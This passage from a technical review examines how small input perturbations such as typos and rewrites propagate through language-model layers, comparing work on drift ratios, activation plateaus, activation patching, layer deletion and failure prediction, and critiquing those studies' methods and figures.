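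Errors can also build up across a compressed model even when each layer absorbs part of the error it inherits. Suppose every layer removes 10% of the inherited error and adds a new error of 1%, and the errors all point the same way. The total is 1% after one layer, 1.9% after two and 2.71% after three, and it keeps rising towards 10%. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates inherited error from newly added error in quantized models. It finds that inherited error can shrink, persist or grow as it crosses layers, and that larger models amplify it less.

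### A test on pruning

Two existing methods, OWL and AlphaPruning, decide how many weights each layer should lose from properties of the layer itself. Jing and colleagues used the drift ratio to correct these allocations. The correction takes the logarithm of each layer's drift ratio, caps it at ±log 3 and subtracts the average over layers, then moves some of the pruning from layers with high values to layers with low ones. For example, two layers with drift ratios of 2 and 0.5 have logarithms of 0.69 and −0.69, so the first keeps more of its weights and the second loses more, while the total stays the same.

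With 70% of the weights removed, the correction lowered perplexity by 7.13% and raised accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tests by 1.02% on average. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. The accuracy gain is relative, and in the published table it is only about 0.4 percentage points. In one setting, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy drops from 47.44% to 39.24% although its perplexity hardly changes, which lowers the average gain. The same row also lists 39.24% for Qwen3-8B, so the LLaMA-2-13B figure may be a copying error.

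A control with random corrections provides the best evidence that the drift ratio carries useful information. For LLaMA-2-7B, pruned with Wanda and with sparsity allocated across layers by OWL, perplexity fell from 30.55 to 23.19 with the real correction and rose to 36.72 with random ones. The unpruned model scores 5.12, so the corrected model is still badly damaged. Jing and colleagues also tuned the strength of the correction on WikiText-2 perplexity, the same benchmark used for the 7.13% figure, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

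ATP, an earlier and much simpler method, does about as well by pruning slightly more at each successive layer. It reached a perplexity of 22.00 in the same setting and, with Wanda, beat the corrected OWL on five of the seven models. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pruning the early layers less, which doesn't require measuring the drift ratio.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, found the middle layers most vulnerable, which seems to contradict the drift ratio results. They measured how well sparse autoencoders, tools that break hidden states into interpretable features, still worked on a pruned model. That measures distortion at the layer itself, while the drift ratio measures how much of an error reaches the end of the network. Pruning can therefore distort a middle layer badly even if little of the error reaches the end.

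### How much of the absorption is real?

Jing and colleagues use relative error because hidden states grow with depth. That growth alone can produce a drift ratio below 1, even if the network does not correct the disturbance. If the hidden states became 4.3 times as long and the disturbance did not change, the drift ratio would be 0.23.

Cosine distance also falls after late injections. The team cites this as further evidence and concludes that the layers rotate the disturbed state back towards the clean one. But the angle also shrinks if the hidden state grows while the error stays the same. An error of (0, 1) turns the state (100, 0) by 0.57 degrees but turns (430, 0) by only 0.13 degrees. Reporting absolute errors alongside the relative ones would show how much of the error the network removes. The evidence that early noise is amplified is stronger, because the ratio can exceed 1 only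 if the error grows by a larger factor than the hidden states.

The nominal 1% may also be misleading for most tokens, because the formula scales the noise to the combined length of all the tokens' activations, and the enormous first-token activations that can distort LRD also inflate that length. If one token's activation has length 1,000 and 100 others have length 10, the combined length is about 1,005. Noise of 1% spread evenly over the tokens then disturbs each activation by a length of about 1, which is 0.1% of the largest activation's length and 10% of each of the others'.

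### Activation plateaus

Another line of research began with the idea that networks should ignore small disturbances. Many researchers think a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere slightly with one another and the model needs some way to stop this interference from spreading. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) tested whether GPT-2 small ignores small disturbances, using ten-token texts. They rotated the last token's hidden state just before the second layer, without changing its length, and measured the KL divergence between the clean and disturbed output probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical.

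Rotating hidden states from real text barely changed the output until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, a large relative change of $2\sin 20° \approx 68\%$, but the output started to change immediately for random vectors with the same mean and covariance. The flat region around a real hidden state is called an activation plateau.

The direction of the rotation also mattered. Rotating towards another real hidden state left the plateau earlier than rotating in a random direction with matched covariance, and plain random directions had much less effect than either. Heimersheim later became less confident in the difference between real and covariance-matched directions, because follow-up work found baseline effects that could explain much of it. Heimersheim also acknowledged that the plateau might exist only because GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors unlike those it normally computes.

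Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 showed how plateaus form. The researchers took two texts that differed only in the last token and moved that token's hidden state in small steps from its value in text A to its value in text B. At each step they recorded where the later activation $x$ lay between its two endpoints, $x_A$ and $x_B$:

$$d = \frac{\lVert x - x_A\rVert}{\lVert x - x_A\rVert + \lVert x - x_B\rVert}.$$

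For some pairs, $d$ rose fairly steadily from 0 to 1. For others it stayed near 0, jumped in the middle and then stayed near 1. The jump became sharper with each additional layer between the point of interpolation and the point of measurement. This held at different depths, though early layers had a stronger effect than late ones.

Each layer needs to contribute only a little. Suppose every layer replaces $d$ with $3d^2 - 2d^3$, a gentle S-shaped curve. A starting value of 0.2 becomes 0.10, then 0.03, then 0.003, while 0.6 becomes 0.65, then 0.72, then 0.80. Values on either side of 0.5 move apart with each layer until almost none remain in between.

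To find which component causes the plateaus, the researchers froze the output of either attention or the MLPs at its average over all the interpolation steps. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, whereas freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus. The MLPs' Jacobians were also small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, the model's normalization step, had nearly the same plateaus. However, that version was an ordinary GPT-2 Large until further training removed its LayerNorm, so its MLPs may have taken over something LayerNorm used to do.

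Plateaus also occur in models other than GPT-2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found them in six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes similar regions in Qwen2 and OLMo. In the 2026 experiments, perturbations in the most responsive directions had, by one measure, about 70 times the effect of those in the least responsive directions.

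### Does the network amplify small noise or suppress it?

Jing and colleagues find that noise of 0.01% grows from every layer they show, while the plateau experiments find that a rotation of tens of degrees hardly matters. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| Experiment | Disturbance | Tokens disturbed | Effect measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | Random noise of 0.01% or 1% | All | Length of the clean hidden states |
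| Jaca and colleagues | Small random noise | One | Nothing (absolute size) |
| Heimersheim and Mendel | Rotation by up to 180° | The last | Clean output probabilities |
| GPT-2 Large, 2025 | Steps from one real state to another | The last | Distance to both endpoints |

Much of the conflict comes from the use of different measures. Noise of 1% turns a hidden state by at most about 0.6 degrees, and noise of 0.01% by a hundredth of that, so both are well within a plateau 40 degrees wide. But a plateau is flat only relative to the jump at its edge, and a disturbance can still grow inside it. Suppose two real hidden states start 50 units apart and end 300 apart, and a disturbed state on the line between them starts 5 units from the first and ends 10 units from it. The disturbance has doubled, yet $d$, its size as a fraction of the distance between the two real states, has fallen from 0.10 to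 0.03. A study that measured absolute distance would report amplification, while one that measured $d$ would report a plateau.

This does not explain why the drift ratio changes with the size of the noise. The effect of very small disturbances should be proportional to their size, as Jaca and colleagues found, so the ratio should stay constant. Near the edge of a plateau, it should rise. But Jing and colleagues see it fall as the noise grows from 0.01% to 1%. They suggest that larger noise engages the nonlinear parts of the network (normalization, the softmax in attention and the activation functions), which pull the hidden states back towards familiar values, though they do not test this. The freezing experiments on GPT-2 Large did test components and point to the MLPs, but they concern plateaus in a different model.

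Rounding is a simpler possible explanation. Computers store each number with limited precision, and *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) reports that the largest relative rounding error is $2^{-11}$, or about 0.05%, in the 16-bit format FP16. For BF16, another common 16-bit format, it is about 0.4%. Jing and colleagues used FP16, so the rounding error of a single stored number could be up to five times as large as the smaller noise they added. Once two runs differ at all, their numbers also round differently, and each layer adds to the difference.

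The smooth transition between the two noise sizes does not rule out a numerical artefact, although they argue that it does. Suppose the network halves every disturbance, and rounding adds an independent error of 0.05%. Noise of 1% then ends at $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.50\%$, a drift ratio of 0.50. Noise of 0.1% gives a ratio of 0.71, and noise of 0.01% gives a ratio of 5. The ratio passes smoothly from absorption to apparent amplification, although the network halves all three disturbances.

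Jaca and colleagues observed such a floor directly. Below a certain size, shrinking the initial noise no longer shrank the disturbance. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found related behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B even with 32-bit numbers. Tiny changes to the embeddings either vanished in the early layers or set off rapidly growing rounding differences. In one test the apparent gain was above 900, although the maximum according to the Jacobian is 615. Averaging over 100 slightly different runs brought it down to about 600. This behaviour set in at larger disturbances with BF16 and at smaller ones with 64-bit numbers.

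Islam and colleagues also report flat regions, distinct from activation plateaus, where the output does not change at all. These regions are about $10^{-10}$ wide in 32-bit arithmetic and exist because the change is too small for the computer to register.

The growth of 0.01% noise may be largely an artefact of FP16 rounding, which could easily be checked by repeating the experiment in 32-bit arithmetic. The result for 1% noise is less likely to be an artefact, because that noise is about 20 times larger than the rounding error.

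The choice of direction probably doesn't explain why the two lines of research got different results. Jing and colleagues used plain random noise, the mildest kind in the GPT-2 experiments, so their noise should have grown less than a more realistic disturbance, not more. The number of disturbed tokens is a more likely explanation. When every token carries noise, attention passes each token the errors of all the earlier ones, whereas a disturbance at only the last token can't reach any other token. Jaca and colleagues found that attention's largest possible gain over a whole text rises roughly with the square root of the text's length, which is consistent with this explanation. But the largest possible gain is weak evidence of how much random noise grows, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

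The experiments also do not settle why plateaus exist. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour error correction that protects individual features, and *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes basins around natural hidden states. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concede that plateaus could instead reflect general robustness learned in training. They also raise the possibility that real hidden states lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the network maps nearby points back onto it, without treating any feature's direction specially.

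## Causal influence: what restoring or removing a layer shows

Sensitivity measures how far hidden states move, but they can move a long way without affecting the answer. To measure causal influence, researchers overwrite a layer's hidden states or delete the layer, then check how the output changes.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching copies saved hidden states from the clean run into the perturbed run, or from the perturbed run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things.

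In the baker problem, copying clean states into the run on the misspelled text tests whether they are sufficient to bring back the answer of 108. Copying misspelled states into the clean run tests whether the clean states are necessary, meaning that the answer fails without them. The two tests can disagree. Suppose components A and B both carry information about the word "twice" to a later component, and the typo damages both:

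| Patch | Later component needs both A and B | Later component needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the perturbed run | No effect, because B is still damaged | Restores the answer |
| Perturbed A into the clean run | Breaks the answer | No effect, because B still works |

Labiosa et al. and Han et al. both copy clean states into perturbed runs. Their results show where a clean state is enough to restore the answer, but not where the model depends on it.

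The hidden state is a running sum, so patching it after layer 8 restores everything the first eight layers contributed at the patched positions. A successful patch there does not mean that layer 8 itself caused the failure.

### Causal tracing

The method comes from causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", makes the model lose the fact. In the third run the noise stays, but the team restores one clean hidden state at one token and one layer. If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{\text{restored}}$ are the probabilities of the right answer in the three runs, then

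$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_*.$$

Over 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average. The MLPs accounted for most of this recovery.

Restoring the state at the last prompt token in the final layers also had a large effect, which Meng and colleagues found unsurprising. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that a clean state there brings back most of the clean computation. Restoring that state after the very last layer always returns the clean prediction, because the next token depends only on the final position's state.

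### Choosing the corruption and the metric

How researchers corrupt the text can change which layers look important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the embeddings with swapping the subject for a similar one of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap.

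Noise may put the model into states that never occurred in training. In a test where GPT-2 small had to pick the right one of two names, the heads that copy names normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name, but with noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. With the swap, the heads behaved as usual, except that the two names exchanged roles.

Typos have some of the advantages of each method. They appear in ordinary training text, but unlike a well-chosen swap, they can change the number of tokens.

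Patching can only trace the difference between the two texts, whatever the corruption. For example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" can identify the parts of the model that process the landmark, but not the parts that work the same way for both sentences.

The choice of metric matters too. Zhang and Nanda express the effect of a patch as the share of the lost margin that it restores:

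$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{perturbed}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{perturbed}}}.$$

In the baker example, the typo cut the margin of "24" over "12" from 1.5 to −0.3. A patch that raises the margin to 0.6 recovers half of the loss, and the model writes "24" again. A patch that raises it only to −0.1 recovers 11%, and the model still writes "12". If we counted only right answers, the first patch would score as a complete success and the second as a complete failure.

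Heimersheim and Nanda advise against such all-or-nothing metrics for exploratory work, because they hide partial effects and can attribute the whole effect to whichever component pushes the margin past zero. Probabilities have a milder version of the same problem, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The margin can also be misleading. A perturbed model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its predictions will still raise the margin. Checking the two logits separately would show when this happens.

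Patching several layers together tends to exaggerate their importance. When Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone.

### Patching curves for typos

Labiosa and colleagues patched one layer at a time on GSM8K and counted correct answers. They define recovery as the share of failures (problems solved on clean text but not on perturbed text) that the patch corrects. Patching all layers at once gives the ceiling, and patching with random noise gives the floor. They treat a model's recovery curve as confirmed only if the all-layer patch corrects at least 80% of failures.

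| Model | All-layer patch | Passes the 80% gate | Single-layer patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | Yes | Best at layers 1–8, reach the baseline at layer 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | Yes | Best at layer 1, above the baseline through layer 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.0% | Yes | Best at layer 23, worst at layer 47 (the last) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | No | Exploratory |
| Mistral-7B | At most 65%, unstable | No | Exploratory |
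| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | No | Exploratory |

In Qwen2.5-14B, patches recovered an average of 73.1% in the early third of the layers, 71.1% in the middle third and 42.3% in the late third. The random patch recovered 20.5%, which was more than the team expected, and they accept that this makes the size of the effects harder to interpret.

The samples are small, with 50 problems for Phi-3.5, 100 for Llama-3 and 84 for Qwen2.5-14B. With 50 problems, a recovery of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring layers are weak evidence that the layers differ.

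### A complete patch would give a flat line

The decline in these curves with depth means that the patch left something perturbed. Overwriting every position at a layer makes the rest of the pass identical to the clean run, so a complete patch would restore the clean run's next-token prediction at any layer, and the curve would stay flat. The decline therefore does not by itself show that a typo does its damage in the early layers.

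The alignment of positions can affect the result of a patch. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, handles texts of different lengths by copying only as many positions as both have. With the typo "a youneg swan", positions 1 to 3 would receive the clean states of "a", "young" and "swan", while position 4, from which the model predicts the next word, would keep the perturbed state of "swan". After an early layer, position 4 can still receive information from the clean states through attention. After the last layer it cannot, so the patch has no effect. Recovery therefore falls with depth even though no layer plays a special role.

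The other candidate is generation. While processing the prompt, each layer computes vectors called keys and values from the hidden states it receives, and attention in that layer uses them again for every new token. A patch after layer $l$ gives clean keys and values to the layers above it, but layers 1 to $l$ have already computed theirs from the misspelled text. In a 32-layer model, attention therefore uses perturbed keys and values in one layer if the patch comes after layer 1, and in 31 layers if it comes after layer 31. With the later patch, the first word of the baker solution would match the clean run, but when the model generated the number of afternoon loaves, nearly every layer would be using keys and values computed from "twcie".

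Labiosa and colleagues do not say how they aligned positions or whether they kept patching during generation, so both explanations are inferences. Causal tracing gives them some support, because patching the last layers has large effects when the patch includes the final token and the test measures only the next word, whereas the typo curves are lowest in those layers. Repeating the patching on questions with one-token answers, using typos that leave the token count unchanged, would test the explanations directly, since both predict a flat line at 100% under those conditions.

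Neither explanation accounts for everything. In Qwen2.5-14B, recovery barely changes between the early and middle thirds, and the best single layer to restore is near the middle, although perturbed keys and values should already be a growing problem at that depth.

Continuing to patch during generation would create another problem, because the hidden states of a correct solution can reveal the answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied states from worked solutions into runs that had to answer the same GSM8K question directly. They concluded that these states contain information that solves the problem.

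The same reasoning applies to the 80% gate. Patching every position at every layer should recover 100%, apart from rounding, and spreading a perturbation's effects across layers can't lower that ceiling. Labiosa and colleagues say that the low ceilings of Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B limit interpretation when effects are spread this way. But a ceiling of 60% or 67% more likely means that the patch missed some positions or put states in the wrong ones. Patches with ceilings of 85% or 90% may have the same fault to a smaller degree.

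It is also unclear what the percentages count. For Qwen2.5-14B, the best and worst layers scored 82.1% and 26.2%, which are 69 and 22 out of 84. No smaller total fits both figures, and 84 is the number of problems the model solved on clean text. The typos probably did not break all 84, since Llama-3-8B kept 87 to 90% of its correct answers under similar noise. The curve may therefore show how many of the 84 the model gets right after the patch, including those the typos never broke.

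If so, the low scores in late layers mean that the patches broke answers the typos had left intact, and 20.5% is the share of answers that survived random noise. The curves would still show that patches work better in early layers than in late ones, but not that early layers are where typos cause failures. Any correlation between patching and LRD would have the same problem.

### Localized and distributed failures

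Han and colleagues used patching to argue that models fail in different ways. Their *Fragile Reasoning* study has 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, 341 with changed names and 336 with reformatted numbers. They used patching and deletion on 60 answers per model that went from right to wrong, and the logit lens on all the pairs.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state at every layer, not just the last, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The first divergence layer, $l_0$, is where the top predictions for the two versions of a problem first differ. From there, the Cascading Amplification Index (CAI) counts how often the difference grows from one layer to the next:

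$$\mathrm{CAI} = \frac{1}{L-l_0}\sum_{l=l_0}^{L-1}\mathbb{1}\big[\Delta_{l+1} > \Delta_l\big],$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the divergences from $l_0$ onwards are 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30, three of the four steps are increases and the index is 0.75. The index ignores the size of the steps, so a negligible rise from 0.020 to 0.024 in four equal steps would score a perfect 1.

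| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Answers flipped, names / numbers | 27.3% / 63.1% | 23.5% / 43.8% | 18.2% / 39.6% |
| First divergence layer, flipped / not flipped | 9.1 / 11.6 | 13.0 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 19.5 |
| CAI, flipped / stable | 0.616 / 0.545 | 0.548 / 0.511 | 0.500 / 0.472 |
| Failures recovered by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
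| Best repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

Flipped answers diverge earlier and have a higher CAI than stable ones in all three models, but the differences are small. A randomly chosen flipped answer has a higher CAI than a stable one 68% of the time in Mistral, 59% in Llama-3 and 56% in Qwen, compared with 50% by chance. In Qwen, the divergence shrinks about as often as it grows, even when the model fails. In Mistral, the average divergence of flipped answers was about 1.7 times that of stable ones at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the last layer. A large gap at the last layer is expected, since the model's answer has changed in the flipped cases.

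The patching results differ much more between models. Han and colleagues overwrote only the positions where the two texts diverge. They call failures in Llama-3 "localized" because patching recovers more than half of them, and failures in Mistral and Qwen "distributed" or "entangled" because patching recovers less than a tenth. In their account, the error passes through a narrow bottleneck in Llama-3 but spreads along redundant pathways in the other two.

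The zero for Qwen is suspicious. If the two versions have the same number of tokens, restoring every changed token's embedding turns the perturbed input back into the original, so the model must give its original answer. A patch after the first layer should do nearly as well, because the error has had only one layer to spread. Redundant pathways in later layers would not change this, since they would all start from almost clean states.

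Labiosa and colleagues also had trouble patching Qwen2.5-7B and a later version of Mistral-7B, while Llama-3-8B passed their gate. They took this as a sign that the procedure was unreliable on those two models, rather than as evidence of how the models fail. Their interpretation seems safer because the three models use different tokenizers. The same edit can shift token positions in one model but not in another, which could explain the different patching results even if errors spread the same way in all three.

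Han and colleagues also deleted components during the perturbed run by setting the output of one attention block or one MLP to zero. In Qwen, deleting some MLP corrected 29 of the 60 failures, and deleting some attention block corrected 24. In Mistral, the figures were 21 and 27. Only this ordering separates "entangled" failures, where MLPs matter more, from "distributed" ones, where attention matters more, and differences of five or six failures could well be due to chance.

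Restoring correct information never helped Qwen, while deleting an MLP helped in almost half of the cases, which is also odd. Luck may explain part of this. A failure counts as recovered if at least one layer's deletion corrects it, so a 32-layer model allows 32 attempts. If each deletion had an independent 2% chance of correcting the answer, about 48% of the failures would recover at some layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends controls that patch unrelated states. A comparable control here would show how many answers an irrelevant disturbance corrects.

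In experiments on GPT-2, emilyzfliu found tentative evidence that deleting some perturbation-sensitive attention heads reduced the damage from perturbations, while other heads seemed to compensate for that damage.

Finally, Han and colleagues tested whether the three categories predict how hard failures are to repair. They fine-tuned a few chosen layers of each model and separately added steering vectors, which are the average difference between original and perturbed hidden states. Steering did best or tied for best in every model, correcting 27 of 222 failures in Llama-3, 14 of 195 in Qwen and 16 of 305 in Mistral. ROME, the weight-editing method that Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing, made Qwen slightly worse and mostly produced malformed answers.

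Llama-3 ranks first, as predicted, but its lead over Qwen is 5 percentage points with a standard error of about 3. Each category contains only one model, so any other difference between the models could also explain the ranking. Even in Llama-3, where patching recovered 72% of the failures, steering corrected only 12%. One reason may be that patching supplies the exact clean state for each problem, whereas steering uses an average vector that contains nothing specific to the problem.

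### Removing and swapping layers

Deleting layers can also show which ones a model needs to process unperturbed text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When a layer is removed, the residual stream carries its input unchanged to the next layer. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions without retraining.

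Both changes did little harm in the middle layers and the most harm in the first and last layers. Removing or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions highly uncertain, so the 72 to 95% figure evidently does not include that case.

Swapping did less harm than removal. If two neighbouring layers add the updates $f$ and $g$, the normal order gives

$$h + f(h) + g\big(h + f(h)\big),$$

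and the swapped order gives $h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))$. When neither update depends much on the other, both are close to $h + f(h) + g(h)$. Removal loses one of the updates altogether.

Lad and colleagues think the early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases. For example, they identified an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that carries information from the first pieces of a split word to its last piece. A typo that breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces would interfere with this step, so early layers plausibly matter for typos, regardless of what the patching curves measure.

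Changing just 5% of top predictions can make a worked solution wrong, because it has many tokens. If each token independently had a 95% chance of staying the same, a 100-token solution would be unchanged 0.6% of the time. Many changes would only alter the wording, but some would alter a number.

Removing a layer can harm maths more than factual recall. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the maths benchmarks GSM8K and the harder MATH500, removing layer 15 or 18 of Llama or layer 23 of Qwen cut accuracy by 60 to 80%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the largest drops were 10 to 30%. The critical layers were largely the same in the base models and in versions further trained with instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning.

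Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning depends on specialized layers. The contrast with TriviaQA may come partly from answer length, since errors have fewer chances to build up in a short factual answer. But length alone would not explain why layers 15 and 18 matter so much more than their neighbours. Qwen also still wrote fluently without layer 23, so removing that layer did not cause a general breakdown, whereas removing the earliest layers made both models incoherent.

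Deletion therefore points to layers 15 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, while patching points to layer 1 in the closely related Llama-3-8B. These results are compatible because deletion tests which layers the model needs, while patching tests where a clean state can undo the effect of a typo. For example, if one middle layer does the doubling in the baker problem, deleting it ruins the answer with or without a typo. In the misspelled problem, that layer still works but receives the wrong input, which a clean state supplied at layer 1 corrects. A small drop after a deletion is harder to interpret because later components sometimes compensate for the deleted layer.

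## Why the size of an internal change does not settle its effect

Restoring or deleting a layer shows where a change matters, but not why one large change leaves an answer alone while a smaller one flips it. The last step of the computation gives the simplest explanation. Ignoring normalization, the margin after the last layer is $m = g\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $g$ is the correct token's unembedding vector minus that of its strongest rival. If a perturbation moves the hidden state by $\delta$, the margin changes by

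$$\Delta m = g\cdot\delta = \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $g$ and $\delta$. The rival wins if $\Delta m$ is below $-m$. A long $\delta$ at right angles to $g$ leaves the margin as it was, while a short one pointing against $g$ can flip a close decision. The vector $g$ is the readout, the direction that decides between these two tokens.

Some directions in the hidden state have little direct effect on the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-2's unembedding matrix responds to about 755 of its 768 input directions and barely responds to the rest. Such directions still account for a substantial part of the residual stream's norm, according to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the first token's state, whose huge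 activations can distort LRD, lies almost entirely in the weakest 5% of directions. A change in these weak directions counts fully towards Euclidean distance but affects the output mainly indirectly. If it increases the hidden state's norm, the final normalization divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together and makes the model less certain without changing its top choice.

Before the last layer there is no fixed readout, because later layers still transform the difference. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, therefore measure a small change by its effect on the output probabilities $p_y$:

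$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(h)\,\Vert\,p(h+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta, \qquad F = \sum_y p_y\,(\nabla_h \ln p_y)(\nabla_h \ln p_y)^{\top}.$$

For a choice between two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the right-hand side becomes $\tfrac12\,p(1-p)(g\cdot\delta)^2$, which depends on both the direction of the step and the margin. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4, so the same step changes the output about 14 times less at the larger margin, where the model is more confident.

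Tanvir and Zhong paired paraphrases of a sentence with edits that changed its meaning but moved the hidden state equally far (to within 10%). The meaning-changing edit had at least twice the paraphrase's effect on the output in 5.8% of the pairs for LLaMA-3, 12.6% for Qwen2.5, 17.1% for Gemma and 24.1% for Mistral. They did not count pairs in which the paraphrase had twice the effect, so distance is probably a worse guide to the effect on the output than these figures suggest.

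### Predicting failures from three numbers

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tried to predict which rewrites of a question would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B on 500 MMLU questions in six rewritten forms, including added irrelevant details and cleft sentences ("It was the baker who ..."). They took all measurements at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses between the letters A to D.

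Let $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ be the differences between the rewritten run and the clean run after layers $a$ and $b$. The predictor applies logistic regression to the margin on the clean question, the displacement $D = \lVert\delta_a\rVert$ and the gain $G = \lVert\delta_b\rVert/\lVert\delta_a\rVert$, turning a weighted sum of the three into a probability. Layers $a$ and $b$ are 52 and 54 of 64 in Qwen, and 38 and 45 of 60 in Gemma.

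The team scored the predictor by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. For the MMLU tests, they used questions and a type of rewrite that they had left out when fitting the predictor.

| Test | Rewrites | Failures | Margin alone | Margin, displacement and gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 2,394 | 193 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
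| Gemma, MMLU | 2,568 | 185 | 0.787 | 0.910 |
| Qwen, ReClor | 604 | 15 | 0.956 | 0.926 |
| Gemma, ReClor | 680 | 14 | Not available | 0.934 |

The MMLU scores are probably a little too high, because the team chose the layers using the same MMLU results. With other pairs of layers, Qwen's score was between 0.869 and 0.923.

Displacement alone predicts much less. Halfway through Qwen, its AUROC was 0.462, slightly worse than guessing. The team also compared failed and successful rewrites of the same question nearer the output, where the failed rewrite had the larger displacement in 68% of pairs and the larger gain in 78%. These results agree with Labiosa and colleagues' finding that divergence separates failures from successes only in deep layers.

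An earlier version of the theory multiplied the displacement halfway through Qwen by the gradient of the margin to predict when the margin would fall below zero. It predicted poorly, with an AUROC of 0.683, well below that of the clean margin alone. It also predicted almost no crossings below zero, even though 8% of the rewrites failed.

Some of the rewrites may have changed the task. An AI-assisted audit of 600 of them rejected every cleft and compound sentence for this reason. The predictor did about equally well on accepted and rejected rewrites (0.953 and 0.961), so its score does not depend on the rejected ones, but some "failures" may be reasonable answers to a changed question.

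The team applied the MMLU predictor without refitting it to ReClor, a set of logical reading questions. For Qwen, it did worse than margin alone, and its average predicted risk of failure was 10.0%, while the actual rate was 2.5%. Replacing the gain with the outgoing displacement $\lVert\delta_b\rVert$ raised the AUROC to 0.978, but the team devised this version after seeing the first result. Gemma is a fairer test because the team fixed both versions beforehand. There, the displacement version scored 0.969 and the original 0.934, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these ReClor comparisons is reliable, because with 15 failures, reranking just one can change the AUROC by up to 0.07.

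The predictor did work as a search tool. On 241 new MMLU questions, the team generated rewrites and kept those with the highest predicted risk, without looking at Qwen's answers. Of these, 20.0% failed, compared with 2.5% of low-risk rewrites. The risky rewrites had no common linguistic pattern, so the search did not reveal a new type of harmful rewrite, as the team had hoped it would.

### Along and across the incoming difference

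Gain measures how much the difference between two runs grows or shrinks within a window of layers. It ignores which way the difference turns. Hu and colleagues recover the direction by splitting what the window adds, $u = \delta_b - \delta_a$, into a part along the incoming difference and a part across it. The longitudinal coefficient is

$$q = \frac{\delta_a\cdot u}{\lVert\delta_a\rVert^2},$$

and the remainder is $r = u - q\,\delta_a$. The remainder is at right angles to $\delta_a$, because $\delta_a\cdot r = \delta_a\cdot u - q\lVert\delta_a\rVert^2 = 0$. Its relative length, $\rho = \lVert r\rVert/\lVert\delta_a\rVert$, is the transverse size. The outgoing difference is then

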